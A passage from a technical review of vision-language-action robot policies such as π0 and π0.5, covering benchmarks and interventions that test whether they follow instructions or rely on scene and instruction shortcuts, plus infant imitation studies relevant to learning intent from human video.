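π0 seems to depend on its instructions more than the others do, but a blank instruction is also an input it never met in training, and that alone could upset it. One experiment in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of π0 with an added steering method still succeeded in 79.0% of runs on Spatial, 96.2% on Object and 69.4% on Long, but only 5.4% on Goal.

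Varied recordings don't necessarily remove the shortcut. Lian and colleagues also trained policies on two large collections of real robot data, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The policy trained without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the one trained with instructions. They suggest that lighting or background can reveal the task even in such varied data. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images look different from those recordings, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded. The one with instructions had a 55.2% success rate, so it probably used the instructions to some extent.

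### Changing what the robot is asked to do

A policy can do well without instructions and still obey them when it has them. Finding out which it does takes a crossed test.

Success on reworded instructions doesn't show that a robot follows them, because a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed too. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on the LIBERO tasks while varying seven aspects of the tasks, including the camera position, the lighting and the wording. Rewording lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. To check whether the models were using the instruction, Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

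Newer models show the same gap. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that a policy called X-VLA scored 96.8% when the wording changed and 6.8% when the task changed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent model, ABot-M0, succeeded on 83.86% of the reworded tasks in LIBERO-Plus, but cautions that this doesn't show that the model understands all language variations.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *LIBERO-PRO* to change the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings, separately or in combination. Models that had scored above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark fell to 0% under some of these changes. When the instruction was a string of random letters, the arm followed nearly the same path as before. It also reached for the salad dressing after the researchers had replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, and grasped the can.

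Some of those failures have little to do with language. When the researchers moved the target, the arm often went to the old location, although the instruction was the same as in training. This shows that the policy had memorized a position, but not whether the image or the instruction triggered the memory. π0.5 had the highest success rate on LIBERO-Goal with moved objects, at 38%, while π0 and an older policy, OpenVLA, scored zero.

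Fang and colleagues designed their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, to show which task a robot attempts. It has 50 new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes, and for every run it records success at the requested task and at the task from training. It also records which object the gripper touched, so a robot that reaches the right object but fails the task gets some credit.

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the training task |
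|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The robots mostly failed here by pursuing the wrong task. π0.5 completed a task in well over half the runs, but usually the wrong one. π0 completed the training task far more often here than its low scores with blank instructions would suggest. A normal instruction seems to have been enough to trigger the trained behavior, even when it was for a different task.

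Fang and colleagues removed the training object from 15 of the scenes and gave the same new instructions. Average success across the three policies rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the robots could do some of these tasks but had been drawn to the familiar object. The other 60% of runs failed even with that object gone, so lack of skill with the new objects still explains part of the result.

Hou and Zhao tested which part of an instruction a policy fails to follow. In unchanged LIBERO scenes, π0.5 had a success rate of 21.4% on 59 new tasks, compared with 93.8% on the original tasks. When they changed which object the robot had to pick up, it succeeded in 29.3% of runs. When they kept the object and changed only the destination, for example from the plate to the stove, it failed in all 260 runs.

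The instruction may also be impossible to follow. *Leap-VLA* describes policies that grasp unrelated objects when the object they were told to fetch isn't there. Their training data contained only successful demonstrations, so every instruction in it fit the scene. The policies also have no action for declining an instruction.

### Training scenes that make language necessary

The bound suggests that recording many tasks in every scene would fix this problem. Guo and colleagues did this in RoboFollow. Most of its scenes have 16 tasks, and the average uncertainty about the task is 3.782 bits. They fine-tuned nine robot models on 3,750 of its demonstrations and scored each model's choice of target separately from its movement.

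The policies learned to use their instructions. In tasks involving spatial relations ("to the left of", "behind"), π0.5 chose correctly 99.1% of the time, and with a blank instruction it completed only 6.3% of the tasks. But when the researchers swapped the objects' positions and kept the instruction the same, its correct choices fell to 45.5%. For π0, they fell from 98.2% to zero.

So π0 had apparently learned to treat each sentence as a label for a place or a motion. This is an instruction shortcut, in which the policy goes to where the named object was during training. A policy will use an instruction that carries information, but the bound doesn't determine how. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) also describes policies that respond to language but still select a familiar behavior that no longer fits. Researchers have experimented on the pathways inside VLAs to look for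 where this happens, as in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026).

Policies also fail to follow instructions about how to do a task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tested whether policies follow directions on how to move as well as on what to do. The policies consistently failed to, including models designed to follow instructions better.

### Strengthening the effect of the instruction

Recording new demonstrations is expensive, so several groups have tried to get more use of language out of existing ones. Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy as it is and exaggerate its response to the instruction. At each step they compute one action with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one from the image alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and the robot carries out

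$$a=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

Suppose the image alone would send the hand to 30 cm, where the ketchup stands, and the request for milk shifts it to 36 cm. Setting $\omega=2$ doubles that shift, so the hand goes to 42 cm, closer to the milk at 50 cm. If the request caused no shift, the hand would still go to 30 cm, whatever the value of $\omega$.

When a separately trained image-only policy supplied $a_{\text{uncond}}$, π0.5's success on the requested tasks in LIBERO-CF rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, but its success on the old training tasks fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. The drop was almost three times the gain, so in many runs the guidance seems to have led the robot to complete neither task instead of the wrong one.

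LangForce changes the training. Lian and colleagues want the policy to prefer actions that reveal which instruction it received, and they measure this with the ratio

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,\ell)}{p(a\mid o)}=\log p(\ell\mid a,o)-\log p(\ell\mid o).$$

If an action is equally likely with and without the instruction, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. If the instruction raises the action's probability from 0.5 to 1, the score is 1 bit.

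To get both probabilities from one network, the method adds 64 trainable tokens, called latent action queries, and gives the action head only those as input. Each token in the backbone can use information only from tokens that come before it, so the queries summarize the image alone when placed between the image and the instruction, and summarize both when placed after them. Training runs the two orders in parallel, and the loss combines the action error from each with a term for the score above. The robot uses only the order in which the queries come last.

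The training loss follows the derivation only loosely. Its language term measures how well the backbone predicts the instruction from the image and the image-only queries. Those queries summarize the image, so they can't add any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The information-theoretic argument therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, and the support for the method comes from its results.

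LangForce raised average success on four SimplerEnv tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. With the queries but not the new objective, success was 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. On a real arm that had to pick one of several vegetables, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts and the ordinary model in 71. With a red block, a color missing from the demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts and the ordinary model in 2. These figures don't separate choosing the right object from handling it well. Guo and colleagues tested LangForce and found that it didn't close the gap in RoboFollow. Neither did guidance of the kind Fang's group uses, a stronger vision-language backbone or extra training on questions about images.

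*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* divides the work between two models:

$$\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\propto \pi^{p}(a\mid o)\,L(\ell\mid o,a).$$

The prior $\pi^p$ proposes actions that make sense in the scene, and the likelihood $L$ scores how well each one fits the instruction. For grasping, the prior is AnyGrasp, an existing network trained on a large collection of labeled grasps to suggest ways of gripping whatever is in view. A second model then learns to choose among these suggestions.

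Suppose the prior gives the ketchup a probability of 95% and the milk 5%. A request for milk has a likelihood of 0.01 if the robot reaches for the ketchup and 0.9 if it reaches for the milk. The products are 0.0095 and 0.045, so the robot takes the milk with a probability of 83%. If the habit is so strong that the prior gives the milk only 0.1%, that probability falls to 8%. The method therefore needs a prior that gives the alternatives enough probability, and a general grasping network is more likely to provide one than a policy trained on one task per scene.

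Several of the same researchers dropped the separate grasping network in their next method. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the action head, which usually starts from random weights. On recordings where the image predicts the action, the action head quickly learns to rely on the image, and its error signals then damage the backbone's language abilities. Their method first trains the action head without language on half of the pretraining data while keeping the backbone fixed. It then adds new layers that receive the instruction and trains everything together.

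The table compares the methods' success rates on two of LIBERO-PRO's changes, averaged over the four suites. In the APT version shown, the backbone kept learning in the second stage.

| Policy | Objects swapped, same instruction | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT | 27% | 28% |

LangForce was much better than π0.5 at new requests and much worse when objects had moved. Xu and colleagues suspect that tying actions so closely to language made the policy rely too little on the image. If so, a shortcut based on the instruction replaced one based on the scene, though success rates alone can't confirm this.

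In a separate pick-and-place test with the architecture held fixed, pretraining the action head raised success on unseen objects from 56% to 84% and on unseen containers from 66% to 92%. The layouts in that test were random, and every task required language. In the familiar LIBERO scenes, even APT failed at about seven in ten new requests.

### What broader training data change

Hou and Zhao tried adding demonstrations of new tasks in the old scenes. Fine-tuning π0.5 on a single new task raised its success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorization. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks was 28%. This fell to 4% when they added the other 39 original LIBERO tasks, possibly because the new examples made up a smaller share of the data. They interpret this as a fundamental limit of current VLAs. But they trained only a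 small set of added weights on one graphics card, so larger training runs might do better.

π0.7 is the best evidence that they can. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, with 14 sequences of three to six instructions. It followed far more of them than π0.5 or its successor π0.6 did. It also did better on requests with unusual wording, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup.

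The researchers also tested requests that go against the habits in the data. In the recordings, robots clearing a table always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in the dish bin. In a crossed test on a real robot, they asked it to put trash in the dish bin and dishes in the trash bin. In another task, the recordings showed food going from the fridge to the microwave, and the robot had to move it from the microwave to the fridge. π0.7 made much more progress than the older models on both tasks.

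On the microwave task, the robot needed generated subgoal images as well as instructions to succeed. These images show what the cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate image model, trained on a great deal of web data, generated them from the current view and the instruction. During training, a picture of the near future helps the policy predict the next action even when the scene already reveals the task, so the policy always benefits from using it. Ai and colleagues noticed that the policy trains much faster with these images. The image model then handles the difficult step of turning the words into a goal.

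Shorter instructions help too. When the researchers asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task they had never demonstrated, it made a few false starts and finished only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps one at a time.

The results for π0.7 are consistent with the failures on LIBERO because the training differed. The LIBERO policies that ignored requests had been fine-tuned on a few dozen tasks, most of them the only task in their scene. π0.7 learned from many tasks, homes and robots, and ran without fine-tuning. When Ai and colleagues left out the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did worse on new short tasks than when they left out a random fifth. They didn't report whether π0.7 still follows unusual requests after fine-tuning on narrow data. A company that records one job at one workstation and fine-tunes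 a model on those recordings is training it on scenes where the instruction adds no information.

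## What the model sees and what moves the arm

A robot that reaches for the wrong object may have failed to find the right one in its camera images, or its network may have located the right object while something else sent the arm elsewhere. The miss looks the same in both cases, but better recognition would help only in the first, because in the second the network already has the information it needs.

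### What a probe can recover

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the policies that kept picking up the original object. These simple classifiers predicted the requested object from the network's activations at the instruction's tokens. They did so almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, both before and after fine-tuning. Yet on the real robot, π0.5 moved toward the requested object in only 10.8% of trials.

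This shows that fine-tuning didn't erase the request, but little more, because the object's name is among the tokens that the probe reads. Recovering "ketchup" from the word "ketchup" doesn't show that the network has matched the word to a bottle in the image, or that the action expert uses the match.

The instruction did affect the actions somewhat. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. They estimated that the instruction supplied 26% to 28% of the information π0.5's action expert draws on in LIBERO, and about 10% on the real robot. Fine-tuning also changed the activations in π0.5's middle layers, which grouped by requested object before it and by scene afterward. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that any of these changes causes the robot to take the wrong object.

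### Telling the two shortcuts apart

*Seeing Is Not Reaching*, by a team from the Australian National University and two other institutions, tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks. The team recorded where the gripper first closed and counted it as a reach if it closed on the requested object.

The first test swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. In 796 of 800 runs, five of the models closed on whatever now stood in the requested object's old place, and they never closed on the requested object itself. π0.5 went to the old place in 121 of 200 runs and to the requested object in 42.

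In this test, a robot relying on either a scene shortcut or an instruction shortcut would return to the old place. To tell the two apart, the team kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. They chose scenes where the requested object was neither at its own training place nor at the place of the scene's usual target. The table shows where the gripper first closed. The few remaining runs ended elsewhere.

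| Policy | Runs | Place of the scene's usual target | Training place of the named object | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models mostly followed the scene. The other three, all from Physical Intelligence, responded to the instruction by going to where the named object used to be.

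This seems to conflict with the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose π0.5 headed for the scene's original target in 86.5% of LIBERO-Object trials. The layout may explain part of the difference. Every LIBERO-Object task puts its target at one of the same two places, so the original target often stands where the named object stood in training. A robot with an instruction shortcut would then pick up the original target and appear to be following the scene. But such a robot should sometimes go to a third object, and Jiang's π0.5 almost never did. The two groups may also have used differently fine-tuned copies of the model.

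### Attention that follows a moved object

The team next measured how strongly the tokens of an object's name attended to each patch of the main camera's image. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which all three π models start, this attention shifts to the object's new position when someone moves it.

The same happened in π0.5. When the team moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on it rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the object received 6.4 times as much attention from the name tokens as an average patch did. In the four other policies measured, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5. The π models already differed in this way before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so the difference arose during their earlier training on robot data.

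BBQ sauce was an exception to the pattern. The words "BBQ sauce" drew little extra attention to the object, even in π0.5. Jiang and colleagues had used the same object to illustrate misplaced attention in π0.5. When asked for BBQ sauce, the model kept its attention on the tomato sauce and grasped that instead. Their example may therefore be unusual for this model.

### Blocking the paths from instruction to action

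Attention on the right object doesn't show that the arm's movements depend on it. To test whether they do, the team blocked each of the two routes by which an instruction can influence π0.5's actions. In the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the instruction, and action tokens then attend to those image tokens. If the instruction asks for a bottle, the image tokens showing the bottle can carry that information. In the direct pathway, the action tokens attend to the instruction itself. The team blocked a route by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, leaving the image, the instruction and the other route intact.

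The table shows 200 runs per condition with moved objects.

| Blocked in π0.5 | Closed on the requested object | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where other tasks had kept their targets. The team didn't count the gripper closing on it as a reach in those two tasks, because the arm could have been repeating a movement learned from the other tasks. This is why blocking the direct pathway gave more completed tasks than counted reaches.

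Blocking the grounding pathway eliminated the reaches toward the moved object, so π0.5 had been using the object's location in the image. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled those reaches, so that pathway had been pulling the arm away from the moved object. In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct pathway blocked. Both pathways direct the arm to the same place in those scenes, so training on them doesn't teach the network which pathway to rely on.

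In a task with orange juice, the team also blocked the instruction from reaching the image tokens and gave the action tokens a request for another object. The gripper closed at that object's training location in all 50 runs, compared with 30 when the action tokens received no instruction. The direct pathway from instruction to action tokens can therefore send the arm to the place where the named object was during training. It isn't the only cause, because the arm still went to the training location in 86 of 200 runs when neither the image tokens nor the action tokens received the instruction.

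Neither cut produced a counted reach to a moved object in π0. So the two related models make the same mistake for different reasons. π0's attention gives no sign that it has located the moved object, while π0.5 has usually located it but still moves toward the remembered place.

### Guidance that treats the pathways separately

The team turned these cuts into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance. π0.5 refines a random plan of movement $A$ into a finished one in small steps of size $\delta$. At each step, the network predicts a velocity $v$, the direction in which to change the plan:

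$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^{\tau}+\delta v,$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished plan. The method repeats each prediction with one route blocked and takes the differences:

$$v_g=v-v_{\text{no names}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{no direct}}.$$

Here $v_{\text{no names}}$ is the prediction when the main camera's image tokens can't attend to the object names in the instruction, and $v_{\text{no direct}}$ is the prediction when the action tokens can't attend to any of the instruction. So $v_g$ is the change in the plan that depends on the image tokens reading the object names, and $v_d$ is the change that depends on the action tokens reading the instruction directly. The corrected velocity is

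$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d.$$

The team set $a=5$, which strengthens the grounding effect, and $b=1$, which removes the direct effect entirely.

Suppose positive numbers move the hand toward the bottle's new position and negative numbers move it toward the old one. The network predicts $v=-2$. With the names hidden from the image tokens, it predicts $-2.6$, so $v_g=-2-(-2.6)=0.6$. With the direct pathway blocked, it predicts $0.5$, so $v_d=-2-0.5=-2.5$. The corrected value is $-2+5(0.6)+2.5=3.5$, which moves the hand toward the bottle.

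On LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, this raised the rate of reaching the requested object from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The team had chosen $a$ and $b$ partly using tasks from the same test. On runs that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those used to choose the values, success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2%.

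The guidance that Fang, Feng and colleagues proposed (see the previous section) strengthens the instruction's whole effect, including the pull toward where the object stood in training. When the team tested it with a can of alphabet soup that had been moved, the arm reached the can in 5 of 50 runs, down from 21 without the guidance. In most runs the gripper closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been in training.

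Separating the pathways helps only if the network has located the object. For the BBQ sauce in its swapped position, the method didn't increase how often π0 reached the object, which was still only 6 of 500 runs. The method also can't give the robot a skill it lacks. For objects moved more than 30 cm, the team replaced $v_g$ with a push toward the object's true position. The robot then reached 81% of the objects but completed only 18% of the tasks, so most of those failures were capability failures.

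### Copying activations between runs

Another way to find out what an activation contributes is to copy it into a different run and see how the action changes. Swann, Papillon and colleagues did this more than 775,000 times in three VLAs, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot (*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, 2026).

In one example, a robot is asked to pick up an apple on the left, with a banana on the right. In a second run, the fruits have swapped places and the robot is asked for the banana, so the correct reach is again to the left. Activations from the second run are then copied into the first. If they encode the object "banana", the arm should reach right, and if they encode the location "left", it should still reach left. Copying early-layer activations at the noun made the arm reach right. Copying later-layer activations at text tokens didn't, but it did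 redirect the arm when the requested object was in a different place in each run. The network therefore represents which object to pick up in its early layers and where to reach in its later layers.

This information is mostly a location by the time it reaches the action expert, and most of it comes from one to three neighboring layers. The group trained a version of MolmoBot with only 3 of its 36 connections to the action expert. That version succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated runs, compared with 46.9% for the full model. On a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials with a similar restriction and 64 without it. The copying experiments covered only the first moment of a task, with 13 pairs of objects in two positions.

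*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports a cruder exchange. At every step, the researchers replaced everything π0.5's action expert reads from the backbone with the backbone's stored output for another task. The hand ended closer to that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 runs without the exchange, but the robot never completed the other task. The stored output also contained the other task's image, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the image.

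A behavioral test in the same work is more informative about goals. The researchers put a different object in the requested object's usual place, then shifted it by 10 cm. In all nine runs, π0.5 followed the wrong object to its new position. It had chosen its target by location, but it adjusted its reach to what the camera showed rather than replaying a fixed path. A probe couldn't have established this, because testing for a goal in the behavioral sense requires letting the robot act in new scenes.

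*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reaches the stronger conclusion that VLAs run motor programs tied to fixed coordinates. The researchers recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while it attempted another. π0.5 followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of episodes, SmolVLA in 52.1% and GR00T N1.5 in 57.0%. But in π0.5 they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert's 18 layers at every step. Little computation comes after those layers, so the model could hardly avoid repeating the recorded motion. The experiment shows that the late activations contain a particular movement, but it provides less evidence about how π0.5 selects a movement without intervention.

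### Backbones that resist a visual cue

The choice of vision-language model as a policy's backbone also affects whether the policy learns a shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then tested them with one task's instruction and the other task's viewpoint. With the largest difference in angle, π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% of these tests and π0.5 in 100%, while SmolVLA never did. Replacing SmolVLA's backbone with an older version of the same model raised the rate to 45%. Neither the size of a backbone nor its scores on general benchmarks predicted how much the policy would rely on viewpoint.

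SmolVLA takes scene shortcuts too. In the test with a changed request, it followed the scene in 167 of 200 runs, and it completed only 10% of the crossed runs here. A model can therefore avoid the viewpoint cue and still fail to follow the instruction.

To estimate a policy's reliance on the cue without running the robot, Gerigk and colleagues defined the action margin:

$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

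Here $h$ is the average activation of the action tokens in the last layer for a crossed input, $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average for training examples of the requested task, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for training examples with the same viewpoint as the input. If $h$ is 3 units from $c_{\text{task}}$ and 1 unit from $c_{\text{cue}}$, and the two averages are 4 units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the activation is closer to that of the viewpoint's usual task than to that of the requested one. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, ranking by margin closely matched ranking by shortcut rate (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match).

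The researchers then blocked the action tokens' attention to the image, the instruction or one another, one layer at a time, and recalculated the margin. In the three models they plotted, information from the image pushed the activations toward the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction pushed them away from the cue in later layers. In the models more prone to the shortcut, the instruction's effect was weak or pushed them toward the cue.

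Their remedy, task scrubbing, makes the image a less dependable guide to the task during training. A small classifier tries to identify the task from the image features, and the features change to make it fail. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error and $w$ sets its weight. The classifier learns to reduce this error. For the image encoder, training reverses the sign of the gradient from the second term, so the encoder learns to increase the error while still reducing the action loss. Wen and colleagues used a similar adversary against copycat policies, but theirs predicted the last action instead of the task.

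The table gives averages over three training runs with the largest viewpoint difference, without and with scrubbing.

| Policy | Success on crossed runs | Attempted the viewpoint's task | Success on familiar combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA, older backbone | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
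| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked in two of the three training runs but reduced success on familiar combinations. In another simulator, where the background color indicated the task, scrubbing raised π0's success on crossed runs from 0% to 62%.

On a real ALOHA robot, the policy had to put a cup on the left or the right. In the training data, purple cups and a blue towel in the background always went with "left". Before scrubbing, SmolVLA with the older backbone followed these cues in every crossed trial, where they indicated the wrong side. After scrubbing, it succeeded in all 40 crossed trials. This test used one training run per condition, and the researchers didn't try the π models on the real robot.

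Probes trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the image features, so scrubbing hadn't removed that information. The researchers also penalized attention to the image directly. By their own measure, this made the action activations depend mainly on the instruction, but π0 still attempted the task associated with the viewpoint in 68% of crossed runs. Both results are reasons not to infer what controls a robot from what its activations contain or where its attention goes.

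Scrubbing requires task labels, and the experiments used at most two tasks. The researchers also chose $w$ based on success on crossed runs, so an engineer who didn't know which cue to cross would have no reliable way to set $w$.

### Robots that approach the right object and still fail

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap between what a VLA seems to intend and what it accomplishes. The paper uses 50 simulated tasks with new objects, wordings and distractions, and counts the intention as correct if the gripper comes within a small distance of the right object at any moment. A fine-tuned π0 met this standard in 84.5% of runs, grasped the object in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. Most of the failures look like failures of capability.

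However, many of the scenes contained only the object to move and its destination. In those scenes, a robot would approach the right object even if it ignored the instruction, so a high score isn't strong evidence that the policy understood the request. When the researchers both added distracting objects and described the target indirectly, π0 approached the right object in only 38.9% of runs. When an orange was beside the orange juice, all the models often moved the wrong object.

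### From LIBERO to real arms

LIBERO probably makes some shortcuts easier to learn than elsewhere. It has only two target places for ten objects, so a network can learn to match each object's name to a place from demonstrations that vary very little. A fault in the LIBERO-PRO benchmark also affected some published scores. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* explains that the released code gave the robot the original instruction but scored it on the new task. With the fault corrected, π0.5 succeeds in about 26% of runs with changed tasks, averaged over the four suites. The 1% in the previous section's comparison with APT may reflect the uncorrected code.

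The wrong choices themselves do occur on real robots. In Jiang and colleagues' six real scenes, π0.5 headed for the original object in 80.8% of trials, close to its 86.5% in LIBERO-Object. The objects' positions matter too. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes a policy for a real UR5e arm that was trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout. The policy succeeded in all 40 trials with familiar positions and in 19 of 20 with reworded instructions, but in only 3 of 40 with the objects in new positions.

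There is less evidence that the causes carry over to real robots. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* blocked pathways and applied its guidance only in simulation, on policies fine-tuned with LIBERO demonstrations. Even π0 and π0.5 returned to old places for different reasons, so an engineer whose real robot does the same would have to repeat the pathway test on that robot's policy before choosing a repair.

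## How intent might be read from human video

Unlike a recording of a robot, video of a person contains no actions that a robot can repeat. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it also doesn't record the forces between hand and object. Engineers first have to turn such video into something a network can learn to predict, and their choice of what it predicts limits what the robot can learn about the person's intent.

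A clip of someone opening a jar could teach a robot four things:

- the motion: the fingers grip the lid and the wrist turns
- the change in the world: the lid comes off
- the sequence of steps: hold the jar, loosen the lid, put the lid down
- the purpose: the person wanted the jar open

In a successful clip all four match, so a robot that reproduces the clip could have learned any of them. They differ when the hand slips, because the motion is almost the same and the lid stays on, but the person still wants the jar open. *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, which compares people with apes, makes a similar distinction between what observers can see, such as movements and end results, and what they must infer, such as intentions.

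### Infants who saw only failed attempts

For *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five toys built for the experiment, so the children couldn't have seen them before. One was a dumbbell that came apart under a firm pull. Some children watched an adult pull it apart. Others watched the adult pull three times, and each time a hand slipped off the end. With another toy, the adult tried to lower a string of beads into a cylinder but dropped them outside it. The adult's face and words never showed that anything had gone wrong.

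Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, repeated this with 19-month-olds and copies of the toys. They added a group that never saw the adult touch anything, only the toy, then a screen, then the finished result. The table shows how often infants performed the complete act within 20 seconds of touching the toy.

| What the infant saw | Meltzoff | Huang and colleagues |
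|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% |
| Failed attempts only | 80% | 54% |
| The toy before and after the act | Not tested | 48% |
| An adult handling the toy without attempting the act | 20% | 25% |
| No demonstration | 24% | Not tested |

An infant who copied the adult's motion would have let a hand slip off the dumbbell, and the adult had not changed the toy, so there was no result to copy. Meltzoff concluded that the infants did what the adult had meant to do. Infants were also willing to copy motions. Nine of the ten infants who watched the adult handle the toys aimlessly copied at least one arbitrary movement, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inward.

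Huang and colleagues suggest that the infants may have learned about the toys rather than the adult. In a failed attempt, the beads brush the rim of the cylinder, which might be enough to give infants the idea of putting them in. When the researchers counted only each infant's first action, 60% of those who had seen the completed act performed it, compared with 32% after failed attempts and 26% after the before-and-after view. But with only ten infants in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference between failed attempts and the before-and-after view. The before-and-after group didn't differ reliably from the control group either.

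The results of Meltzoff's second experiment are harder to explain by the toy alone. A machine with pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled and slipped off, much as the hands had done. Although both groups of infants watched closely, 10% of those who watched the machine then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 60% of those who watched a person. But the experiment used only one toy, and infants may learn less from an unfamiliar machine for reasons unrelated to intent.

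### Infants who copied an odd method

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) tested whether infants take a person's circumstances into account. As Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) recount in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, infants watched an adult turn on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. She either had her hands free or pretended to be cold and used both hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the 14-month-olds who had seen free hands tried the lamp with their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands. The proposed explanation was that an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, while an adult with occupied hands used it because she couldn't use her hands.

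The head movement and the lit lamp were the same in both versions, so something about the blanket made the difference. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment and got a similar result (71% and 29%). Then they had the adult wear the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up, so the infants got used to it. Her hands were just as occupied as before, but 73% of the infants copied the head movement. If infants had been reasoning about why she used her head, they should still have copied it rarely. Beisert and colleagues think the strange outfit had distracted the infants who weren't used to it.

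Another explanation is that infants lean on their hands when they touch a lamp with their heads, so they more readily copy an adult who does the same. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) dispute the evidence for this explanation in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. In two studies with 63 children, Heimann and colleagues found no reliable difference in copying between when the adult's hands were visible and when they were covered, although 50% of the children in one study and 42% in the other copied the head movement. The adult in these studies gave no hint of being cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket harder to notice.

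Gergely argues in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that one-year-olds interpret actions without attributing mental states. On this view, infants infer an action's purpose from its result and the circumstances, which seems easier for a robot than inferring mental states.

Both experiments are crossed tests that an engineer could run on a robot. The disputes suggest controls for the robot version. One is to show the objects without the attempt. Another is to include the unusual scene in the training data beforehand, because a blanket that distracts an infant resembles a distribution shift that disrupts a policy. Both the distraction and the shift change behavior without any inference about a goal.

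### Hand movements and step labels

The most direct way to use human video is to treat the hand as if it were a robot. A network estimates the position $p$ of the hand relative to the camera. Since the camera is on a moving head, software also estimates the camera's orientation $R$ and position $t$ in the room, and combines them:

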